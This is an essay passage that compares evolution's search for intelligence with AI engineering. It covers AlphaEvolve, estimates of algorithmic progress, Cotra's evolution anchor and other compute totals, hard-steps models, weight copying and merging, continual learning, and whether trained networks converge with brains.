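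AlphaEvolve, a system that Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), combines selection with informed guesses. It improves computer programs in a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that scores any version automatically.
2. A language model reads some of the earlier versions and their scores, and proposes an edit.
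3. The computer runs the new version and scores it.
4. A database stores promising and varied versions for the model to build on, and the loop repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also sped up a key calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

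A random change to a program usually breaks it. The language model has learned from a vast amount of code, so its edits are far more likely to run and to improve the program. This removes much of the waste in mutation, while selection can still work without a gradient. But the method needs a quick, reliable automatic test, and there is none for whether a brain plan would lead to a more intelligent system. The 1% saving is a real but small case of AI speeding up AI development.

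### How fast is AI improving?

One measure of progress in design is how much less computing a network needs each year to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about 4 times a year, and said that his team had estimated 1.68 in 2020.

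Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. An earlier estimate had put the total improvement from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Using experiments on small models and results from other papers, they could account for a factor of less than 100, or about 1.5 times a year. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computing used. The rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the system.

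Even the lowest of these rates is far higher than the rate at which the human brain grew, since it took about 2.5 million years to triple in size. However, size and efficiency are different things, and neither measures intelligence.

Test scores can rise even faster. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve every puzzle. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model at the test's release in March scored 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

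On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% on another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The software around a model can greatly affect its score, so comparisons over time should use only the standard scores. But a rise of 62 percentage points in six months reflects better methods, more computing and probably more effort on this kind of task, so it doesn't measure how fast engineers find better designs.

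AI systems have also begun to do some of the searching. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

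Amdahl's law suggests why the two findings are compatible. If Claude's 26% had taken no time at all and everything else had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone only

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx1.35$$

times as fast. This treats a share of the work as a share of the time, which is only roughly right. For AI to speed up research several times over, it would have to take over most of the slow steps, and returns to extra research may also diminish.

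### What slows engineers down

GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so a company can't try thousands of architectures at full scale. Small experiments help only if their results hold at larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues show that they sometimes don't. A test on small networks would have greatly understated the transformer's advantage. Engineers may have rejected other good ideas because they looked unimpressive in small tests.

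Current AI systems also learn from what people have already worked out. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, while a 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Training takes far less time than a childhood but uses roughly 100,000 times as much language. Erden adds that no model can learn from data that don't exist, which would matter most when AI has to go beyond existing knowledge.

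This is too pessimistic for problems where a machine can generate its own data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and within a day was beating the best existing program in each. But these games have exact rules and clear results. Experiments in biology or economics are much slower and often have no clear score.

Engineers have needed decades where evolution needed hundreds of millions of years, but this comparison makes their search look faster than it is. They could copy some of evolution's solutions, which is much easier than finding them. Artificial neurons imitate real ones, and the networks that first made computers good at recognising images took their layout partly from studies of the visual cortex. Language models learn from text produced by evolved brains. Engineers also knew from the start that a network of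 simple units could think.

Engineers can get stuck, too. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Researchers had the main ingredients of modern neural networks by the 1980s, but processors then were poor at the large parallel calculations these networks need. The networks became popular only after researchers adapted graphics chips made for video games. Hooker describes a 2012 image-recognition project that used 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team did nearly the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

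Chips now work best for the types of neural network that have already succeeded. A design that needs different operations runs slowly on them, so it gets worse results for the same money and attracts fewer researchers. More interest from researchers might have justified making a chip for it. Hannun sees a similar danger in research fashions, which lead people to refine existing models instead of exploring new ones. In both cases, engineering reaches something like a local optimum.

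Unlike natural selection, a company or a government can fund a worse design for years because it expects a better one to follow. A few researchers, for example, kept working on neural networks through decades when most of the field preferred other methods. Funding a worse design gets more expensive as the established design improves, because the new design has to compete with everything people have already built around the old one.

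## How much computing would it take to repeat evolution's search?

Gradient descent takes much better steps than mutation and selection, but evolution took far more of them, because huge populations of animals lived, competed and bred in parallel for more than 500 million years. We can compare that search with the training of an AI system by estimating how much computing it would take to imitate all the nervous systems involved.

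### The evolution anchor

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate. TAI means "transformative AI", a system that could transform the world economy. Cotra used several quantities from biology, which she called anchors, to guess how much computing it would take to train one. Her evolution anchor is all the computation in animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. She multiplied three rough figures:

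1. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.
2. Tiny animals have always vastly outnumbered large ones. Estimates for nematode worms run from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> alive at once, and she takes 10<sup>21</sup> as typical of the whole period.
3. A nematode has several thousand synapses, so she allows each worm 10,000 FLOP/s.

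$$10^{16}\ \text{s}\times10^{21}\ \text{animals}\times10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Seven billion humans, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, together perform about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10<sup>25</sup>. For nearly all of the past there were few humans or none, so worm-sized animals account for most of the total computation.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had earlier counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed 10<sup>19</sup> insects with 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied the total by ten to include other animals. Their estimate was therefore for simulating 10<sup>25</sup> neurons at a time over a billion years. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, and the most detailed they considered needs about ten million times as much.

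Hannun compares 4 billion years of evolution with a few years of learning, but does not give a total for the computing involved. One way to estimate it is to suppose that a single human brain had run for the whole 4 billion years.

| What the estimate counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human brain for 4 billion years | 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 10<sup>21</sup> worms for 600 million years (Cotra) | 10<sup>41</sup> |
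| 10<sup>25</sup> simple model neurons for a billion years (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| The same neurons in the greatest detail | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

The single-brain figure leaves out the populations that made evolution a parallel search, although it also treats bacteria as if they had human brains. Cotra's total is lower than Shulman and Bostrom's partly because she assigns worms only about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom give their estimate as the speed needed to finish in one year, 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The lower number looks like an error, since even their least demanding neuron model gives about 10<sup>34</sup>.

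### What the totals leave out, and what they overcount

Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate a world as well as brains. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that Cotra's total omits the computing needed to simulate that world. He notes that the computer game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, and that a supercomputer built to simulate the atmosphere runs at 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.

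Both numbers are tiny compared with 10<sup>25</sup>, so one such world would add almost nothing if all the worms could share it. But a weather model has no detail at the scale of a worm. Simulating the world would double Cotra's total if it took 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. If every worm needed its own copy of Minecraft, the total would rise to 5 × 10<sup>48</sup>. Sempere says he doesn't know how large the error is. It depends on how much detail the animals need and how much of it they can share.

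Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler world, designed to reward abstract reasoning, would probably work better for evolving intelligence than a close copy of nature. That is plausible, but nobody has evolved general intelligence in either kind of world. Cotra lists other omissions, including the forerunners of neurons. She adds that simulating the simplest animals' DNA might take more computing than simulating their nervous systems.

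The totals also include much waste. Populations were as large as their food supply allowed, which may be far larger than a search needs. Many deaths were due to luck. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as immune systems rather than intelligence, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 25 would reduce Cotra's total to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which one B200 chip could perform in about five seconds, so a range that wide hardly constrains the answer.

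Hannun also writes that a designer can save computing by starting the simulation with organisms that already copy themselves, but that anything the designer fixes in advance may rule out a route to intelligence. He favours starting from something like simple many-celled organisms and letting the rules of mutation and reproduction evolve too.

### How does AI training compare?

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, one of the largest published estimates for a single AI system. The worms in Cotra's estimate would together perform that much computation in 50 seconds, and her total is 200 trillion times larger.

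Newer models may well have used more, but this would make little difference. A data centre the size of Colossus 2, filled with B200s, could do about 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in three months at full speed. To reach 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, it would have to run for about 3 trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

Engineers have built systems that write, program and recognise objects without repeating evolution's search, using a tiny fraction of the computing in Cotra's estimate. In 2020 she made a similar point with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Training AlphaStar took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than her estimate of evolution's computing in one second. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

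But engineers began with ideas taken from brains and with text that people had written, so the factor of 200 trillion does not measure how much better they are at searching. If people wrote the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training data at one word a second, their brains would have done roughly 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP while writing, about 20 times as much as Grok 4's training took. That excludes the computation their brains did to learn what they wrote about.

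Cotra gave the evolution anchor, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, a weight of 10%. She put 80% on possibilities that needed less computing and left 10% for the chance that even 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would be too little with the methods of 2020. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her central forecast of human-level AI around the 2050s now looks too late. This could be because AI needs less computing than she thought, but it could also be because spending has grown faster.

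### Does our existence show that intelligence is easy to find?

Evolution had no foresight and still produced human intelligence. Moravec and Chalmers take this as a reason to think engineers can produce it too. Moravec compares intelligence to flight, which birds and insects showed to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the argument. In one, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. To do 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in a year, they would need a machine about 3 trillion times faster than the B200 data centre. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that ordinary computers had recently taken 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, and at that pace closing the gap would take more than 80 years. In the other version, engineers design intelligence themselves, without rerunning evolution. If a blind process found intelligence without much difficulty,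 good designs can't be extremely rare, and people who can plan should be able to find one.

Both versions assume that human-level intelligence was not very hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that it evolves on only one life-bearing planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Anyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would still live on a planet where it had happened. Our own existence therefore can't tell us whether intelligence evolves on most such planets or on almost none.

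This affects the evolution anchor too, because Cotra's total covers only one planet. If one in a million planets with animals produces a species like ours, a search would need about 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP to succeed reliably.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Suppose someone tosses a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms and haven't yet seen its number. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour possibilities in which more people exist, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads.

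Under self-sampling, our existence tells us nothing about how easily intelligence evolves, provided we compare ourselves only with other evolved intelligent beings. Under self-indication, someone who starts out thinking that easy and hard intelligence are equally likely should conclude that easy intelligence is 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely, because it would produce that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data. Self-indication also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we initially give that any chance at all. The argument from evolution would be much stronger if it did not depend on self-indication.

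### What other species can tell us

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors, but guarantees nothing about other branches of the tree of life. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which observers don't need in order to exist. If we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by 100 to 1.

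Octopuses, crows and elephants also evolved their abilities in learning, memory and tool use separately from us, so getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably did not take extraordinary luck.

However, all these animals started with neurons, which may have evolved by luck. The brains of crows or octopuses may also work in ways that evolution could not extend to human level, much as a chess program's methods don't carry over to other tasks. No other living species has reached human level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. Convergence is therefore decent evidence about how hard it is to evolve the intelligence of a crow, but little evidence about how hard it is to get from there to human level.

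### The hard-steps model

The dates of evolution's major changes are another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. He saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should be close to the Sun's lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should have found ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that Earth is a rare exception.

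In his model, evolution has to pass $n$ "hard steps" in order, each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Most planets fail. Among those that succeed within the habitable period $t_h$, step $m$ comes on average at

$$\langle t_m\rangle=\frac{m\,t_h}{n+1}$$

as Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, explains. With four steps and 5.5 billion habitable years, the averages are 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years. The actual difficulty of each step drops out. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking several locks within an hour. If we hear only about the people who succeed, a lock that normally takes a million years seems to take about as long as one that normally takes ten hours.

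The model can still put an upper limit on the number of hard steps. The chance that a successful planet with $n$ hard steps finishes them by time $t$ is $(t/t_h)^n$, where $t_h$ is how long the planet stays habitable. Earth will probably become uninhabitable in about a billion years, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish that early. With a hundred, only about two in 10 billion would. Evolution on Earth could therefore have passed a few very difficult steps by luck, but not hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one is likely to fall within the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

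Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They reject Carter's assumption that the pace of life's evolution was unrelated to the pace of change on the planet. The early Earth could not support humans, or perhaps even the first complex cells and animals. On their account, each became possible only when the environment had changed enough, and humans appeared late because suitable conditions arose late. They offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved it.

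Watson accepts that life and the environment changed together, but keeps hard steps in his model. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen evolved only once, and the oxygen then took hundreds of millions of years to build up in the air. Large animals appeared more than a billion years after complex cells. With such delays included, the model fits two or three hard steps instead of three to six.

Both accounts explain why humans arrived late, so it is hard to decide between them using dates from Earth's history. Observations of other planets might help. Watson predicts that telescopes may find atmospheres like the early Earth's, but probably none like those that followed the rise of oxygen. Finding several oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life would count against his version.

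For AI, it matters which evolutionary steps were hard. Mills and colleagues list the steps that eight earlier publications proposed as hard, and all eight include both the origin of life and *Homo sapiens*. Engineers don't need to reinvent living cells or photosynthesis, so if evolution needed great luck to produce those, that would not be evidence about how hard it is to build a mind. But if the last step, from apes to people, took great luck, we would have a reason to expect a blind search to fail. Finding oxygen on distant planets would not show whether that step was hard.

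## Is the engineered design space wider, or only different?

Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search, and they can build systems that could not have evolved in any line of animals. The argument's third premise is the stronger claim that engineers have *more* designs open to them than evolution does. This would clearly be true if they could also build everything evolution has built. At present they can't, because nobody knows how to make anything like living brain tissue from scratch.

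### Copying, editing and sharing

A trained network is a list of numbers that a computer can copy exactly. Most of the software advantages that Bostrom identifies, and that AI Impacts reproduces, follow from this. Engineers can change one part of a digital mind and see what happens, make as many copies as the hardware will hold, and give all the copies the same goal. The copies could swap memories, and engineers could add specialised parts for subjects such as programming, much as people have specialised circuits for vision.

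Sotala points out that a child usually needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, while a copy of a digital mind needs only a free computer. A digital mind could also try out changes on thousands of copies of itself and delete the ones that got worse. Some of these abilities are now routine:

| Ability | In use in 2026 | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Companies run many copies of one model for different users | Copies of a human mind |
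| Pausing and restoring | Developers save the weights during training and return to them after a failure | Restarting a tired digital worker from a rested "snapshot" |
| Editing | Fine-tuning, and small add-on sets of weights for particular tasks | A system that understands its own design well enough to rebuild it |
| Merging | Copies average their updates during training; developers combine fine-tuned models | Copies in everyday use that pool what each learned in the last hour |
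| Memory and modules | Searchable databases, image-processing parts, libraries of reusable skills | A built-in sense for computer code, as direct as our sense of sight |

Editing a trained model is hard because nobody chose the individual weights, so an engineer can't look up which ones hold a given fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found a way to change single facts in a language model, and used it to make a model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that as such edits accumulate, a model loses earlier edits and other abilities, first gradually and then suddenly. Still, a researcher can undo the damage by reloading the old weights, which a surgeon can't do with a brain.

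*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts digital computers with analogue ones that exploit the quirks of their own circuits. Hinton calls the analogue kind mortal because everything it has learned is lost when its hardware fails. A new analogue machine can learn from an old one only by imitating its outputs, which is slow, but thousands of identical digital copies can study different data and average what they learn.

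Averaging works because of how gradient descent treats examples. If $K$ copies start from the same weights $w$, and copy $k$ measures its error $L_k$ on its own equal share of the data, the joint update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial w}$$

Copies of a model can each study a different share of the data and then average their updates, which produces the same step a single machine would have taken after studying all the data itself. Developers train large models this way, usually exchanging updates at every step. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) had eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, and got about the same quality with 500 times less communication. Two people can't average their brains, because no synapse in one corresponds to a particular synapse in the other.

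CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. Speech carries about 39 bits a second. A 400-gigabit network link, a common type in AI data centres, is ten billion times faster:

| What one mind sends | Bits | By speech | By network link |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that an adult has stored, on an estimate Bostrom quotes | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10 months | 0.0025 seconds |
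| One bit for each of a trillion weights | 10<sup>12</sup> | 810 years | 2.5 seconds |
| A trillion weights at 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 13,000 years | 40 seconds |

However, most of those bits carry nothing new. Suppose 10,000 copies each read a different 1,000-word article. At about one bit per character, the articles contain about 50 million bits in total, so sending a full set of weights takes about 300,000 times as many bits as sending the articles themselves. Sharing weights matters more for skills that are hard to put into words. A copied network can do whatever the original could, whereas a violinist can't teach a pupil to play well just by explaining how.

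OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") objects that today's language models don't learn while people use them. It adds that rounding differences between chips prevent copies from computing identical results, and that different data may require opposite changes to the same weight. Rounding is a minor problem, because training tolerates much larger errors. But commercial models don't average their weights to pool each day's conversations, so Hinton's description fits training much better than everyday use.

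Opposite changes cause difficulty when developers merge separately fine-tuned models. A simple method subtracts the original weights from each fine-tuned model and adds all the differences back to the original. If one model raised a weight by 0.2 and another lowered it by 0.2, the merged model loses both changes. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement that drops the small changes and keeps the larger ones that agree in direction. Bostrom also notes that minds need a common format to swap memories directly, so two unrelated AI systems could not do it easily.

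Machines that can be copied exactly may also use more energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) argues that hardware becomes more efficient when it computes with its own physics instead of simulating the process digitally. But such chips all differ slightly, and a network trained to work around one chip's irregularities won't run properly on another. A machine as energy-efficient as a brain might therefore have to be mortal too, since its network could not simply be moved to another chip when its own failed.

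### What engineers can't build

A brain grows from a single cell, replaces most of its molecules while it works, and keeps learning for decades on about 20 watts. No artificial system does all of this.

Living tissue also copes with changes that the organism's ancestors never faced. Pezzulo and Levin describe flatworms whose heads disintegrate in a barium solution. The worms then grow new heads that work in barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of their genes. Tissue can also adjust to cells of unusual size, whereas a car factory could not cope with bolts eight times too big. In newts, a ring of eight to ten cells normally forms each kidney tubule. When researchers produced newts with much larger cells, fewer cells formed the same tube, and when the cells were largest, a single cell curled up to form it.

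These are physical abilities, though, and a thinking machine may not need them. A technician can replace a failed chip in a data centre and reload the weights from a backup. Self-repair would matter more to a robot far from any technician. The gap in learning matters more for intelligence.

### How much experience does learning take?

A child who heard 20,000 words a day would need about 1.5 million years to hear the roughly 11 trillion words that trained Llama 3. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, puts the gap even higher, with current models at a millionth of human efficiency.

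Part of the gap arises because companies training models have had plenty of text and little reason to use less of it. The BabyLM Challenge of 2023 asked researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, about what a 13-year-old has heard. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models did better on tests of grammar and language understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. But the models could go over the same text many times, which a child can't, and the tests covered much less than a 13-year-old can do with language.

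Children also take in far more than words. In four years, a child is awake for roughly 16,000 hours. If each eye sends the brain a million bits a second, the child receives about 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits in that time. Llama 3's tokens come from a vocabulary of 128,000, so 15 trillion of them take up at most 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. At the highest rate that Zheng and Meister allow for the optic nerve, the child would have received over 20 times as much data as the model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used a similar calculation to argue that text alone is a poor source of training data for a machine.

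This doesn't remove the puzzle, because what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next, and children born blind learn to speak without any visual input. For language at least, people seem to learn far more from each example.

People also use less energy to learn. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) finds that training a model with 10 billion weights takes about as much energy as a person's whole body uses in 25 years, about 22 megawatt-hours. The brain also has no separate training phase, so people can use what they learn immediately.

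However, a model has to learn only once. Dividing 11 trillion words among a billion users gives 11,000 words each, about half of what a child hears in a day. Needing many examples therefore matters less for a system that can be copied. It still matters where few examples exist, as with a rare disease or an unsolved problem.

### Can a model keep learning after its release?

Employees often need months of learning on the job before they are very useful. AI researchers call this continual learning, and neural networks are bad at it because of the forgetting that Erden describes.

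Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, and its error is $(w-1)^2$ on task A and $(w+1)^2$ on task B. Training on A sets the weight to 1. Training on B then moves it to −1, and the error on A rises from 0 to 4. Training on both at once would have set the weight to 0, with an error of 1 on each task. Real networks have enough weights to do both tasks well, but training on B alone does not protect the weights that performance on A depends on.

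Brains seem to avoid this by storing new memories separately at first. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus records events quickly, using groups of neurons that overlap little, while the cortex changes gradually. Google Research's prototype, Hope, likewise updates some parts of its network faster than others, and it did better than a standard transformer on language tests. But Gabe Goodhart, an AI engineer at IBM, says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that this does not solve forgetting.

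Developers have several partial remedies for forgetting. Hou and colleagues review work in which models of up to 10 billion weights learned new material with almost no loss when a little old text was mixed in. They also report that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on answers from other sources. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so its behaviour tends to change only as much as the new task requires.

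Most commercial systems keep the same weights between versions and store new information outside them. An agent can save notes in a database or keep adding to the text the model reads before it answers. Patel describes AI companies as betting that models will eventually be able to read six months of work experience at once, which might make learning on the job unnecessary.

Hou and colleagues doubt that longer contexts can replace continual learning. Models make uneven use of very long texts, and a summary can leave out the reason for a decision, so the system later undoes a hard-won improvement. They therefore expect that systems will also need lasting memory and updated weights.

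*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeatedly updating a model's weights makes it less able to absorb new knowledge. A company that moves to a better base model also has to redo its specialised training. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service that updates a model from its experience in use and replays earlier experiences to limit forgetting.

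Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. In August of that year, Hou and colleagues still described a collection of partial methods. Even if one of these methods works well, Goodhart sees a reason for caution. Companies rely on a model behaving consistently from day to day, and a model that kept learning might behave differently for each user.

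### Do constraints produce better designs?

The brain's limits may be part of why it works well. In *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, the neuroscientist Akarca argues that evolution found efficient and often surprising solutions because animals had to save material, space and time. If so, freedom from those limits might give engineers more designs without giving them better ones.

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) tested what one such limit does, in a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They gave each of a network's 100 units a position in a three-dimensional box. The network had to remember a goal and then choose the move that led towards it. Training minimised

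$$E=E_{\text{task}}+\gamma\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|\,d_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two units and $c_{ij}$ measures how easily signals pass between them through the whole network. The penalty makes long connections expensive, and $\gamma$ sets how expensive. The researchers trained 1,000 networks like this and compared them with 1,000 whose penalty ignored distance.

The networks with a wiring penalty developed several features of real brains together. Their units formed tightly connected groups with only a few links between groups, units that handled similar information lay close to each other, and the networks used less activity to do the task. But the networks without the penalty could also learn the task, which was easy. The experiment is good evidence that saving wire helps explain why brains look as they do, but it doesn't show that saving wire improves thinking.

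*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that a constraint can help. A genome is far too small to list a brain's connections, so Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small "genomic" network to generate a large one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair builds the large network.

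For reading handwritten digits, the small network had about 1/300 as many adjustable numbers as the large network it generated. The large network still recognised over 90% of digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. On harder problems, networks generated this way also adapted better to new tasks, probably because the small network had room only for general patterns. They showed no such benefit on simple problems.

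Engineers can reply that they are free to use a constraint where it helps and drop it where it doesn't. In the wiring experiment, a researcher can remove the wiring penalty by setting $\gamma$ to zero, which no animal can do. Image recognition researchers have already adopted a constraint and later dropped it. Early brain-inspired networks applied the same small filters across the whole picture. A 3 × 3 filter has 9 weights, while connecting every point of a 100 × 100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 100 million.

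In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues largely dropped that constraint by using a transformer. It did worse than the older networks after training on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on hundreds of millions. The constraint helped when data were scarce, but became a handicap as the training set grew.

The reply assumes that engineers can tell which constraints are useful. A brain's features evolved together, and the benefit of one may depend on others that engineers have left out. Engineers can test a feature by experiment, but if it doesn't help, that may only mean they copied too little of the brain.

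### Do trained networks come to resemble brains?

If very different systems keep arriving at the same solutions, there may be fewer good designs than the size of the design space suggests. Researchers test this by showing the same pictures to an animal and a network. They then try to predict a neuron's response $y$ from the activity $x_k$ of the network's units,

$$y\approx\sum_k b_k x_k$$

choosing the numbers $b_k$ on some of the pictures and checking the prediction on the rest.

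Yamins and colleagues (2014) compared neural networks with recordings from monkeys' brains. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area, although nobody had trained it on brain data. The best network explained about half of the predictable variation in those responses. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with recordings from people who were reading or listening, and the best models explained nearly all of the predictable variation in some of the recordings.

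Later work makes these results look less impressive. Feghhi and colleagues (2024) re-examined some of the language data and found that, when it was divided in a common way, the language models did worse than a trivial model that used only how close together in time the recordings were. The method can also find a match when the similarity is only partial, since it may use thousands of a model's units to predict one neuron.

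The similarity may also shrink as networks improve. Linsley and colleagues (2023) found that newer image classifiers, including some more accurate than people, predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons worse than earlier ones did. When Geirhos and colleagues (2019) gave networks an image of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, the networks tended to classify it as an elephant, while people saw a cat.

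In navigation research, too, networks have resembled the brain partly because of choices the researchers made. Many mammals have grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves around. In 2018, Banino and colleagues trained a network to keep track of its position, and units much like grid cells appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) then trained more than 11,000 such networks. Most learned the task, but grid-like units appeared only with particular choices about how the network reported its position.

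Beyond edge detection, the evidence that networks and brains converge is mixed. Even good matches are hard to interpret, because networks learn from pictures that people label and text that people write. If the most accurate networks really are becoming less like brains, there is more than one good way to recognise an object.

### Which kinds of thinking system exist?

The diagrams by Solé and colleagues form three maps of thinking systems, broadly defined:

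| Map and its axes | Natural systems | Artificial systems | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly without neurons: spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Single cells, slime moulds, immune systems | Engineered bacteria, "xenobots" built from frog cells | Living cells on chips |
| Mostly with neurons: agency, computation and interaction | Worms to humans, insect colonies | AI programs and robots, mostly with low agency and little interaction | Robots controlled by cultured neurons |
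| People with AI: AI complexity, human control and depth of exchange | (people are part of every system here) | (AI is part of every system here) | People using chatbots, and perhaps future brain implants |

On the second map, AI and the more capable animals lie far apart in agency, which Solé and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{A}=\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\right|$$

where $\pi$ is the system's way of choosing actions and $J$ is how far it can expect to stay from breaking down. Agency is therefore high when survival depends strongly on acting well.

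On this definition, having a backup lowers a system's agency, however well the system plans. So the gap comes partly from copying and restoring, which Bostrom counts as advantages. It shows that engineers have built few systems that look after themselves, but it isn't good evidence that AI systems think less well than animals.

Empty regions can also fill up. The part of the third map with complex AI and rich conversation was largely empty until language models arrived. Such systems had always been physically possible, but nobody knew how to build them. Solé and colleagues expect hybrids to fill more of the gaps, though they warn that adding designed genes to a cell can have unexpected and even lethal effects, because the cell's parts did not evolve to be engineered.

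Since the axes have no units, nobody can measure whether natural or engineered systems cover more of these maps. Each group currently includes designs that the other lacks, so the engineered space is different, but the evidence doesn't show that it is already wider. In the long run engineers have the advantage, because they can also work with living cells, while natural selection has no comparable way to start using transistors. Robots controlled by cultured neurons already exist, although the neurons are fragile and the robots can do very little.

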